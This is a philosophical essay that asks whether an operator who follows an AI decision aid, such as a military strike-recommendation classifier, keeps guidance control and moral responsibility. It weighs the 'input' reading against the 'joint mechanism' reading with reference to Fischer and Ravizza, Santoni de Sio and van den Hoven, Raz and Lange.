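# AI decision support: an input to human deliberation or part of the deciding mechanism

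## Decision aids and the control that responsibility requires

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation, while the person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious scans, employers use them to rank applicants, and armed forces use them to classify what their sensors detect. The operator is the person who receives the output and approves it, rejects it or acts on it. When she follows a recommendation, it is less clear whether the decision is hers in the sense that matters for praise and blame. The aid may have only supplied a reason for her decision, or it may have done some of the deciding. On theories that tie moral responsibility to the process that actually produces an action, one has to know which of these happened before one can say who is responsible for the result.

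Much of the philosophical writing on machines and responsibility developed around systems that act after a human has made the decision to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from autonomous weapons, which "once launched will select and engage targets without further human intervention". The worry there is that nobody controls what follows from the decision to launch. A decision aid, by contrast, finishes its work before the operator decides, and nothing happens in the world until she does. The worry in this case is that she may not have controlled the decision itself, given what went into it.

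Some systems fall between decision aids and autonomous systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which swerve the plane out of danger. Pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency but can override them. A system that acts unless somebody vetoes it is closer to an autonomous system than to an aid, whose recommendation has no effect until somebody approves it.

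In a hypothetical case, a watch officer sits in an operations room with a video feed, a map and her rules of engagement. A vehicle appears on a road near a friendly position, and software that combines data from several sensors labels it "hostile, strike recommended". She must approve or refuse the strike, and no missile launches unless she approves. She approves, and the vehicle turns out to have been carrying a family. Nobody had drugged or threatened her, and she believed the label.

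Knowing that a person pressed the button does little to settle whether she had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and able to intervene and still lack control in any sense worth having, for instance if her job amounts to hitting a button by reflex when a light comes on. A theory of control has to describe what is missing in such cases.

### Guidance control

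The theory at the centre of the debate comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set it out in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine everything anyone does. Determinism seems to threaten the power to have done otherwise, so instead of basing responsibility on that power, they look for control in the way an action actually comes about.

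Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a driver who turns right in a car with working steering and could have turned left instead. In a second version, the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, which would have sent the car to the right even if he had tried to go another way. He never tries, so the fault has no effect and he guides the car exactly as before. Fischer says this driver still has guidance control but lacks regulative control, the ability to make the car go another way. He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. Harry Frankfurt had earlier made the point with more drastic examples, in which someone is ready to interfere with the agent's brain if he leans towards choosing differently, but never has to.

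Suppose, similarly, that a commander stood behind the watch officer, ready to press the button himself if she refused. On this theory, his presence does not by itself relieve her of responsibility, because he did nothing and her approval came about just as it would have without him.

An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive.

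Fischer says he uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the "way" an action comes about, and that he does not intend to treat this as a thing, although the word suggests a device in the head. Ordinary practical reasoning is one such way, and reasoning while a surgeon stimulates your brain is another.

A mechanism is reasons-responsive if the agent who acts from it can recognise reasons (receptivity) and can act on the reasons she recognises (reactivity). Nobody manages this every time, so the theory has to fix how much is enough. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the conditions in exact form:

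- A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. Those scenarios must also form an understandable pattern.
- A mechanism is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises the reason, and she does otherwise because of it.

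Moderate responsiveness combines weak reactivity with regular receptivity, and at least some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini use a concert ticket to illustrate the pattern that regular receptivity requires. You buy a ticket for $50, but would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. If you would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, your grasp of reasons looks too strange to ground responsibility, even though you would have recognised the reason at $5 million.

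In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the 1998 book that later appeared online, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue that responsibility requires a stronger capacity to recognise reasons than to react to them. They place moderate responsiveness between a strong standard, which they reject as too demanding, and a weak one, which they consider too lax. A mechanism only has to react to a sufficient reason in one scenario because, they claim, reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any.

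The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged that claim with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred counts as responsible on their theory, but add that he need not be blameworthy. For them, being responsible means being a suitable candidate for attitudes such as resentment or gratitude, and whether anyone should blame him, all things considered, is a further question.

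Because this standard is so low, reactivity will rarely distinguish one operator from another. An officer who approves nearly everything the software labels hostile, but who would refuse to bomb her own headquarters, is weakly reactive. Telling operators apart therefore depends mostly on receptivity, which has its own problem. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps you and who can recognise everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. His mechanism seems to meet the standard for receptivity, which allows some blind spots, even though he could not recognise the one reason that counted. But if the blind spot disqualifies his mechanism, he also escapes responsibility for slapping other people, whose pain he does understand. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that an adequate theory must at least require the agent to be able to recognise the sufficient reason that was actually present.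 This seems right, and it matters for decision aids because a classifier with a good average record can still have a blind spot for the kind of vehicle the operator is assessing.

Fischer's ownership condition adds to responsiveness the requirement that the agent have taken responsibility for the mechanism she acts from. Hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could leave someone with reasoning that responds to reasons very well, but Fischer holds that she still would not be responsible, because the reasoning would not be her own. Fischer (2006) restates three requirements for taking responsibility in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. The agent must see that her choices have effects in the world, she must accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment because of how she acts, and both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. People normally acquire these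 beliefs growing up. Fischer is willing to give up the second requirement, since it exempts a philosopher who reasons like everyone else but has talked himself out of believing in responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example of ownership that resembles the use of a decision aid. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know that you are relying on a random procedure, and you cannot blame the coin for the result. Because a coin does not respond to reasons, any responsibility you have must come from your decision to toss it. An officer who resolves at the start of her shift to follow the software in every case has made a similar decision.

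Guidance control is only part of what responsibility requires. Fischer accepts the traditional view that responsibility also has a knowledge condition, which an agent can fail to meet without any defect in her control.

### What the test holds fixed

Both definitions above include the words "the same kind of mechanism", so to apply the test we first identify the mechanism that actually produced the action. We then hold that kind of mechanism fixed, vary the reasons, and see what the agent would have recognised and done. Frankfurt's bystander does not affect the result, because if he interfered with the agent's brain, a different mechanism would be operating.

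Nobody can therefore run the test before deciding what belongs to the mechanism and what is merely input to it. This seldom causes trouble when a person is thinking alone, but the watch officer's mechanism can be identified in two ways. On the input reading, her own mechanism takes in the label and weighs it, much as it would a scout's report. On the joint reading, she and the software together form the mechanism that decides.

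The two readings can give opposite results for the same officer and software. Suppose that the officer habitually approves whatever the software recommends, and that the software is rather good. If the vehicle were an ambulance, the label would almost always read "protected, do not strike". On the joint reading, the officer and the software both stay fixed when we imagine an ambulance on the road. The label changes, she refuses, and the pair has responded to the reason not to strike. On the input reading, only her habit stays fixed, and the label is one of the circumstances that may vary. In some scenarios, a faulty sensor leaves the label "hostile" on an ambulance whose red cross is plainly visible on her video feed, and she approves the strike anyway. If she would do so in all such scenarios, it is hard to call her mechanism regularly receptive.

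Suppose instead that the officer is attentive, but the software attaches "hostile" to anything that stops beside a certain wall. On the input reading she does well, because she refuses whenever the feed shows her a red cross. If the feed is too poor to show anything, she has reasoned soundly from bad information, and any excuse she has lies in what she did not know. On the joint reading the software's insensitivity is a defect in the mechanism itself, and if she has no means of correcting it, she may lose guidance control.

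The joint reading faces a further difficulty, because the conditions require that *the agent* recognise the reason. When the software detects an ambulance and the officer reads a label, it is not obvious that she has recognised that there are wounded people inside. A defender of the joint reading could say that relying on a dependable label is a way of recognising a reason, or could rewrite the condition so that recognition anywhere in the joint mechanism is enough. Rewriting the condition would change the theory itself, because the conditions describe what a person can see and do.

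Fischer and Ravizza do not settle where the line goes. When Michael Bratman asked how they tell one mechanism from another, they answered, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on distinctions that strike them as natural, and invite readers to check that they have been consistent. They do think that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which somebody has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation, or in which the inputs undergo direct electronic manipulation. So in their view a sufficiently corrupt input can change what kind of mechanism is operating. But their examples involve secret brain surgery, whereas the watch officer knows that the software is there. They also say that an agent need not know everything about the causal origins of a mechanism's inputs or about its inner workings, so the officer's ignorance of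 how the classifier works does not settle the question either way.

Carl Ginet proposed avoiding the problem by dropping mechanisms and asking instead whether the agent, as she actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. Fischer found the idea attractive but doubted that it helps, since one would then have to say what counts as the agent as she actually was. The example of an officer at a console supports his doubt, because she has some dispositions only while the software is running, and one would still have to decide whether to count them as hers.

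The gap is understandable because Fischer and Ravizza set out to explain cases such as phobias, hypnosis and brain surgery. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, they were concerned mainly with mechanisms inside a single human mind. Fischer and Ravizza's silence about machines should not count as support for either reading.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to human-machine systems. Drawing on theories of the extended mind, they assume that autonomous systems are part of the decision-making mechanisms through which people act. If so, the two conditions of guidance control can serve as a basis for judging whether people control those systems. Reasons-responsiveness becomes tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by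 the snow in the background fails this condition, however good its score, because it responds to the wrong feature. The reasons the system tracks can belong to designers, commanders or legislators rather than the operator. Ownership becomes tracing, which requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Both conditions are necessary for what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control, but a system can satisfy both while somebody uses it for a bad end.

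### What "responsible" can mean

People who disagree about the watch officer may also be using the word "responsible" differently. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separates three senses using the example of Herbert, a personnel manager with sole authority over hiring. Herbert offers a job to Abigail and turns down April, who complains of ethnic discrimination. A panel finds Herbert responsible. If the panel means accountability, he is open to blame or sanction. If it means answerability, he is the one who can be called on to explain and justify the decision. If it means attributability, the decision expresses his own values and shows him to be someone who discriminates.

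The watch officer may be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. An inquiry can reasonably require her to justify her approval, and she may have a justification to give. It would be much harsher to say that the death of a family expresses what she cares about. Whether she deserves a sanction is a third question, which depends on what she controlled and what she knew. Fischer thinks his conditions fit several concepts of responsibility, including one on which being responsible means that others can legitimately demand an explanation from you.

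A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise without any ill will. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Tracing requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and here they are split between the two groups. Philosophers dispute whether true gaps exist, and Kozlovski notes that the meaningful-human-control framework is neutral on this. Its practical aim is to design systems so that some properly prepared person is in a position to bear the responsibility.

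### Why the reading of her approval matters

On the input reading, an inquiry into the strike focuses on the officer. Investigators would ask whether she weighed the label against the video feed, whether she could have recognised a reason to refuse, and whether she was entitled to trust what she read. If her reasoning was sound, she had control of her approval, and the software's error affects her blame as a scout's mistaken report would. The error may excuse her by limiting what she could have known.

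On the joint reading, whether she has control depends partly on the software's own capacities. It also depends on whether she has taken responsibility for a mechanism that includes the software, and having taken responsibility for her own reasoning as she grew up may not be enough. If the mechanism fails either condition, she may lack guidance control even though she was alert and conscientious. Responsibility might then lie with the people who built or deployed the system, or with no one.

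On either reading, the officer may be blameless or culpable. An officer can be blameless on the input reading because the software misled her, and culpable on the joint reading because she knowingly adopted a way of deciding that she had good reason to distrust. When the officer is attentive and the software is reliable, she will usually have had control on both readings. The readings give different results when only one of those conditions holds, as when an officer approves everything and the software happens to be excellent.

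## The case for treating a recommendation as an input

The input reading is the more familiar way to describe what happened in the operations room. The officer had a label on her screen, and she made up her mind about it. Spelled out, the argument for this reading runs as follows:

1. People reason from instruments, maps and advisers all the time, and none of these becomes part of their reasoning.
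2. The operator can weigh the aid's output and can refuse it.
3. Nothing happens in the world except through her judgement.
4. So her own mechanism takes in the output, and the aid is not part of that mechanism.

### The premises and the watch officer

Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism behind a decision fixed and asks how the agent would have decided in other circumstances, so it only makes sense if some of what influences her counts as circumstances. If everything that shaped a decision were part of the mechanism, we would have to hold fixed even a map that an officer glanced at, and could never ask how she would have decided with a different one. The comparison of recommendations with maps and advisers gets much of its force from this argument, which shows that an influence can stay outside the mechanism, though not that every influence does.

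The officer's label also differs from a map. A map shows her where the road goes, but she still has to work out whether to strike. "Strike recommended" is already an answer to that question. A human adviser might give her the same answer, and we don't usually think of a commander's adviser as part of the commander's mechanism. But an adviser is a second person who reasons for himself, and others can hold him responsible for his advice, which they can't do with software. The aid supplies what an adviser would but is itself more like an instrument. A closer comparison might be the printed dosing table on a hospital ward. It gives the nurse an answer and nobody can blame it, yet it still seems natural to say that she consulted it and then decided.

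The claim that the officer can weigh and refuse the output treats two abilities as one. Her ability to refuse is easy to check, because the console has a button for it. On Fischer's theory, however, it matters whether the process behind her approval was sensitive to reasons for refusing, and the button is weak evidence of that. The power to refuse does not matter in itself, as the example of the commander behind her showed.

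A system can detect more cases than people do without helping them detect more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the system had caught more arrests than dispatchers had, and faster, though a smaller share of its alarms were correct. Researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls, in which dispatchers could agree with an alert, disagree with it or ignore it. The alerts made no significant difference to how many arrests the dispatchers identified, and the dispatchers seem to have largely neglected them.

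This gives the input reading some support, since it would be odd to call a system part of the deciding mechanism when its output hardly affected the decisions. Yet the dispatchers may not have weighed the alerts either, because an operator can reject an output, as well as accept one, without assessing it. The system gave no explanation, so they could not tell from an alert whether it was right. No study has established why they disregarded the alerts, but Hildt thinks that poor training, distrust and the number of false alarms may all have contributed.

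The claim that nothing happens except through the officer's judgement is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that no missile launches without her approval. The console is built to require her approval, but it can't guarantee that she uses her judgement in giving it. The philosopher Dina Babushkina stresses that a decision is not yet an action, so after seeing an AI system's output a person can still look for more evidence or change her mind. The watch officer has that opportunity, but she may instead approve the strike by reflex, without using her judgement.

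Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the same premises hold for the officer's eyesight. She can weigh what she seems to see and reject it, as people do with mirages, and what she sees can lead to a strike only through her judgement. But her eyesight is presumably part of how she decides, not an outside source she consults. One could insist that what she sees is also an input to her reasoning, but then something could be an input without being outside her.

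So a defender of the input reading has to add that the software was already outside the officer, which is the point in dispute. He can reply that Fischer and Ravizza sort mechanisms by what seems natural, and that it seems natural to count her eyes as hers and a classifier on a server as something she uses. The reply is fair, but it makes the input reading a default that a good enough reason could overturn.

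### Four things an output can be

How much the officer can weigh depends on what the software gives her. At one end is an instrument reading. A range finder, for example, might show that the vehicle is 900 metres from the friendly position and has not moved for four minutes. She can ask whether the instrument is working and whether fog or heat might have affected it. If she accepts the reading, she still has to decide what it implies, since the driver may have stopped to plant a bomb or to change a tyre.

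When a scout radios the officer that the men in the vehicle are armed, he is giving her testimony. She can consider whether he is honest and competent, and she can ask where he is standing and how sure he is. The label "hostile" resembles testimony because it is a statement in words. However, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to model AI systems as testifiers, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. Some writers respond by revising the definition. In practice, the officer has no sincerity to assess, only the system's reliability, so the label is more like the range finder's display than its wording suggests.

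Advice with reasons gives her the most to evaluate. Suppose the screen shows "strike recommended" with the grounds for it: the vehicle matches one that fired on the position yesterday, it is approaching, and it has no medical markings. She can check each of these against the feed. She might notice that the camera shows only one side of the vehicle, so the other side could have markings, or that yesterday's vehicle was a common model. She might also think of something missing from the list. If the displayed grounds are the ones that produced the recommendation, this kind of output best fits the input reading, because she weighs the considerations for and against the strike herself.

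A bare verdict, like the dispatchers' alert or the label in the original case, is a conclusion without its grounds. The operator can compare it with what else she knows and consider the system's record, but she can't examine the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.

In an extreme example from Babushkina, you have to decide whether to adopt an animal you cannot see, and all you have is a system's output that it is a dog, with a percentage attached. You don't know that the system, like the classifier of wolves and huskies, relies on snow in the picture. Since you have no other information about the animal, it makes sense to ask what you need to know about the system. Babushkina argues that anyone in this position is morally and rationally obliged to evaluate the output as a reason. If you can't establish that it is a good reason to believe the animal is a dog, you should look for other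 confirmation or accept that you are taking a chance.

The obligation seems real, but it concerns how an operator ought to treat a verdict, and an operator may not do so. Babushkina herself describes AI systems as plugging into people's decision-making and taking over parts of it, which fits the joint reading at least as well as the input reading.

### Reasons that replace one's own

So far, weighing an output has meant adding it to whatever else the operator knows. But people also respond to what others tell them by setting their own reasoning aside. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and he calls his answer the service conception of authority.

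Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, sets out the theory as three claims. The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The normal justification thesis is that an authority is justified to the extent that those people are more likely to do what they have reason to do if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves. The pre-emption thesis is that the directives purport to replace people's own judgement about what to do.

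An arbitrator's ruling differs from advice. Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, who rules that the fence must move. If one of them treats the ruling as advice, he adds it to his own view of the boundary and may conclude that the fence should stay. That defeats the purpose of going to an arbitrator. The ruling already reflects the evidence about the boundary, so he would count that evidence twice if he weighed it again alongside the ruling. The ruling replaces only the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to consider, so if the neighbour learns that the arbitrator took a bribe, he can still act on that.

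An officer who treats the label in this way does not weigh it against the video feed, because she takes it as settling whether the vehicle is hostile. She can still consider matters the software was not built to assess, such as whether her rules of engagement allow a strike so close to a village. If she also takes "strike recommended" as settling those matters, she has set aside nearly all of her own reasoning about what to do.

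She may defer for some reason other than the software's accuracy. *Two Logics of Authority* (Rosen, 2014) distinguishes epistemic from decisionist authority, which its subtitle describes as a contrast between reason and fiat. A classifier can't settle anything by fiat, so any authority it has must come from being likely to be right. But her commander might order her to follow the label unless she can show that it is wrong. She would then have a reason to follow it even when she thought it unreliable, and that reason would rest on the commander's authority.

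Raz's account also makes it important that people can know whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani (2021) doubts that this is feasible. The officer would need grounds for thinking that the software classifies vehicles of this sort, in this light and terrain, better than she does. A single accuracy figure from the manufacturer wouldn't give her those grounds.

*Second-Order Reasons* (1989) contains a different criticism. A second-order reason is a reason about how to treat one's other reasons, and the kind Raz describes isolates a person from the underlying considerations. According to the article, people in institutions commonly rely on second-order reasons that do not isolate them, and using these requires familiarity, often close familiarity, with the underlying values. An instruction to presume the label is correct unless the contrary evidence is strong could work this way. The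 officer would give the label extra weight, but she would have to keep watching the feed to know how strong the contrary evidence was.

### AI systems as authorities on what to believe

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether an AI system could have this kind of authority over its users' beliefs. He uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an epistemic authority for someone in some domain if she correctly believes that it can and will help her reach her goals there, such as forming true beliefs, because it is substantially better placed than she is. Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify, as long as authority depends on being reliable and better placed and does not require having beliefs or intending to communicate.

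By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions, and opposes the idea that accuracy obliges people to rely on them. For the watch officer, much of this dispute is about the word "expert". She defers to her range finder about distances without thinking of it as an expert, and she could have equally good grounds for deferring to a classifier.

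Lange uses the name AI Preemptionism for the view that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument for it is that if a source is reliably better than you are, mixing your own judgement into its verdicts will tend to make you less accurate.

Suppose the software is right about 95% of vehicles and the officer, working alone, is right about 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23% of vehicles, and the software will be right in 19 out of every 23 disagreements. If the officer always follows the software, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right 87.5% of the time.

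By the same figures, she is right and the software is wrong in 4% of cases, and she loses all of these if she never overrides the label. If she overrode it only in half of those cases, where a red cross is plainly visible, she would be right 97% of the time. The track-record argument is therefore a good reason not to override the label on a hunch, but little reason to disregard clear evidence the software has probably missed.

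Lange rejects preemptionism partly on these grounds. No authority has considered everything, he argues, but a system with an excellent record can lead people to assume it has already considered their evidence. Users can often tell when a human expert contradicts himself or departs from the standards of his field, but an AI system gives them fewer such warnings. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained diagnosis ends up depending on a conclusion she does not understand.

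He proposes a total-evidence view instead, on which the output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. On the version he develops, she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system, as when an army tests the software in desert and uses it in snow.
- She has evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of farm vehicles with the label "hostile".
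- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four situations arises, the officer defers to the label and does not blend it with her own impression of the vehicle. She uses her own reasoning to look for grounds not to defer. This brings Lange's view closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. Lange also accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities in his sense, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

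Following his rule takes more independent judgement than it might seem. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing what it says on its authority. To find out whether the software is any good, the officer has to compare its labels with what she can see or later learn. If she has stopped forming her own views of the vehicles, she has lost one of the main ways to notice that the software has got worse.

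### Whether an operator who defers still decides

An officer might defer completely to the software's label on whether a vehicle is hostile, because she has read the validation reports and concluded that at night the software identifies hostile vehicles better than she does. When the family's vehicle appears, she would read the label "hostile," see that her rules of engagement permit a strike on a hostile vehicle at that spot, and approve the strike.

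The best argument that the officer decided by her own mechanism is that deferring was itself her judgement. She had reasons for it, and she would have stopped if a technician had told her that ice was covering the sensors. People constantly defer like this without losing control of what they do. A patient who takes the pills her doctor prescribes still acts for her own reasons, and she would stop if they made her ill. When we apply Fischer and Ravizza's test by varying the officer's reasons for trusting the software, her actions vary with them in an understandable pattern. She doesn't know how the software arrived at the label, but Fischer and Ravizza allow that an agent can be ignorant of where her inputs come from.

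On the other hand, her only judgements about hostility were about the software, and she had made them before the vehicle arrived. She never considered whether the people inside were fighters or a family. If the feed had shown a child waving from the window, she would still have approved, because she had decided to disregard the feed. Todd and Tognazzini propose that the agent must be able to recognise the sufficient reason that was actually present. This condition is hard for her to meet, because the reason not to strike was the family, and she had closed off the only way she could have learned of it.

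Her ability to stop deferring doesn't fully answer this. It lets her respond to reasons for doubting the software, such as ice on the sensors. A child at the window is also a reason for doubt, but she will not treat it as one because her policy is not to take the feed into account.

The case against seems stronger for an officer who defers completely, but it is much weaker for one who follows something like Lange's rule. The second officer also lets the label settle most cases, but she would refuse because of the child, which she would treat as a reason the software had plausibly missed. Facts about the particular vehicle can change what she does, even if on most nights they don't. Much therefore depends on whether she is still looking for grounds to refuse, which her record of approvals may not show.

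Someone who defers completely can still be responsible for adopting that policy. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that people who outsource epistemic work in research to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the group behind the design. But a person can be responsible for the results of a policy without having judged each case under it.

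Suppose, then, that the fully deferential officer did not have guidance control of this approval. It still would not follow that the software was part of the mechanism. A defender of the input reading can say that the label was an input throughout, and that the officer's own mechanism was not receptive enough because it amounted to little more than acting on labels. On that account, she lost control by the way she chose to use the software, which remained outside her mechanism. The difficulty for this defence is that facts about the vehicle did help to determine whether she approved, and they did so only through the software.

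## The case for treating the aid as part of the deciding mechanism

When the fully deferential officer approves a strike, facts about the vehicle affect what she does only through the software. Her reasoning does little to explain why she struck this vehicle and spared the one before it, since both times she read the label and followed it. The outcomes differed because of how the classifier processed its sensor data. On the joint reading, this is a reason to count the classifier as part of the mechanism that decided.

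### From autonomous systems to aids

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supply much of the argument by extending guidance control to human-machine systems. The extension works only if the system is part of the mechanism through which the person acts, and they do not argue that every system is.

One can accept that a decision aid might be part of the deciding mechanism without believing in the extended mind, the idea that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry (2020) argues that control can be spread across a person and a device, and thinks this may be easier to defend than the claim that thinking can be. His example is a sports photographer using an autofocus camera. A sensor compares two images of the runners, and the camera adjusts the lens until the images coincide, in less than a second. The photographer aims and presses the shutter, while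 the camera controls the focus for him. Gentry leaves open whether such control bears on moral responsibility, so the example shows at most that a person can control a result through a machine.

The idea of a mechanism does not obviously rule out counting the aid as part of one either. Taylor (2016), in *Remixed Responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Michael McKenna's worry that if the finest details of the brain defined a mechanism, no one could plausibly hold it fixed while imagining different circumstances. Taylor replies that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property, which we lose sight of if we try to reduce it to such details. The reply concerns human agents, but if we identify mechanisms by how they respond to reasons and not by their material, being made of silicon does not exclude a component.

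Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were mainly thinking of autonomous systems, where there is a strong motive for including the machine in the deciding mechanism. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that selects its target an hour later. If the mechanism ended with the commander, the selection would fall outside it, and we couldn't use the theory to assess whether the selection responded to reasons. The motive is weaker for an aid that only recommends, because we can assess the operator's reasoning instead.

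They do include "interfaces that support decision-making" in the system whose behaviour must vary with human moral reasons, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which restates their account, also mentions decision-support interfaces. This supports treating the aid as part of the deciding mechanism less than it seems to, because a system can include a part that only informs another part. For example, a chart is part of a ship's navigation system even though the navigator only consults it.

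Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's use of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge comes closer to what a decision aid does. Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief varies with the facts. Suppose you see a tennis player serving for the match in a televised Wimbledon final and conclude that he is the champion. In fact, rain had stopped play and the channel was showing last year's final, in which he beat the same opponent. He goes on to win this year's final too, so your belief is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost. They apply this to a method that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target. The method should indicate children if they are there, and not otherwise.

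If an officer relies entirely on the software, her method is to read the label. She would read it just as well if the classifier were worthless. Whether the method would have revealed children depends on the sensors and the model behind the label, so we can't assess the method without including them. The software can therefore be part of how she finds something out, but the argument needs a further premise about what the aid does to show that it is also part of how she decides.

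### Detecting, weighing and selecting

A mechanism that responds to reasons has to pick up the facts that count for or against an action, weigh them and select an option. An officer with only a video feed does all of this herself. She notices that the vehicle has stopped and has no markings, judges how much this matters, and decides whether to strike. When she works with the software, sensors pick up the features, a model weights them, and a threshold turns the result into "strike recommended". If the officer performed these tasks, we would count them as part of her mechanism. A defender of the joint reading can argue that these tasks make the decision responsive to reasons, and that they remain part of the mechanism when they are moved to a server.

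The argument applies more to prescriptive aids, which recommend an action, than to descriptive aids, which only report or classify facts. A classifier that labels a vehicle "hostile" weighs evidence about what the vehicle is, but it leaves the operator to work out what to do. A prescriptive aid may also weigh the considerations for and against the action it recommends, which leaves the operator little to work out.

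The Eurotransplant system described in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (Hanson, 2009) fits the argument well. Computers draw up priority lists for donated organs, taking account of compatibility, age, waiting time, the distance between donor and recipient, and the balance among the participating countries.

Suppose a doctor offers a kidney to the first patient on such a list, and the second patient asks why he did not get it. The first patient may have ranked higher because she had waited two years longer, but the doctor may know only that she ranked higher. If the second patient had waited longer instead, he would have got the kidney without the doctor needing to notice the difference. The allocation responds to waiting time, which is a reason of fairness, but the doctor's own reasoning responds only to positions on a list. Fischer and Ravizza are interested in how an action actually comes about,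 and the offer to this patient came about through the ranking, even if a defender of the input reading can distinguish the allocation from the doctor's decision.

Hanson draws a more radical conclusion from cases like this. He thinks the combination of people and machines is what acts, and that it may be morally responsible. The joint reading of guidance control does not require this. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the agent is responsible and never her mechanism, just as we blame a person and not her practical reasoning. So the familiar reply that we don't punish computers is no objection to the joint reading.

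### Thermometers, hammers and dosing tables

If an aid can be part of the deciding mechanism, it is hard to see what would exclude simpler devices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury column follows the room's temperature. A nurse might give a drug whenever a patient's temperature passes 39 degrees. If tracking a relevant fact were enough to make something part of a mechanism, the thermometer would be part of the nurse's deciding mechanism.

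Hanson accepts results of this kind. On his principle, all the people and things an action requires belong to the subject that performs it. A student who looks up a book acts together with the library's database and software, and even the subject that drives a nail is a person together with a hammer. The same principle would also include the workbench. If the mechanism contains everything an action needs, we have nothing left to vary when we test how it responds, which is the problem that arose earlier for maps.

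The argument from functions does not rely on this principle. A hammer does not detect, weigh or select, and a thermometer only detects. A nurse who reads the thermometer still has to know why 39 degrees matters and whether the drug is safe for this patient.

The printed dosing table is harder to exclude. Whoever compiled it weighed the drug's benefits against its risks at different ages and body weights, and the table gives the nurse a dose. A defender of the joint reading could point out that the nurse has to find out the patient's age and weight and look them up, whereas the watch officer's software gets its data straight from the sensors. The defender could then require that the facts reach the aid without going through the operator. That would exclude the table, but also a diagnostic program into which a doctor types the symptoms, and it is hard to see why the typing should matter so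 much.

Gentry offers a more principled restriction. He requires a controller to receive feedback about the thing it controls, as a thermostat does but an ordinary toaster on a timer doesn't. This excludes the thermometer, which doesn't control anything. It also seems to exclude the classifier, which observes the vehicle but does nothing to it, and this is a problem for the joint reading. Saying that the software controls the officer's choice would make her the thing under control, not a partner in controlling something else.

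Gentry also considers the objection that the photographer and the camera both exercise control but do not form one system. They may simply be two controllers that affect each other, since causal contact does not make two things parts of a whole. Gentry replies with an idea about groups from the philosopher Robert Wilson. When a corporation buys out a competitor, the people who make up the corporation together do exactly what the corporation does. In the same way, the photographer and camera together take focused pictures, and so does the system they constitute.

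This answer is less convincing for the watch officer. Both sides can agree that the camera and photographer produce a picture together, but only someone who already accepts the joint reading would agree that the officer and the software decide together. On the input reading, the officer makes the decision, using the software's classification.

So the objection defeats any version of the joint reading that rests on tracking alone, or on the fact that the operator could not have acted as she did without the device. The argument from functions still holds, but it leaves unclear whether dosing tables count as part of the mechanism, and it needs a further criterion for where the mechanism ends.

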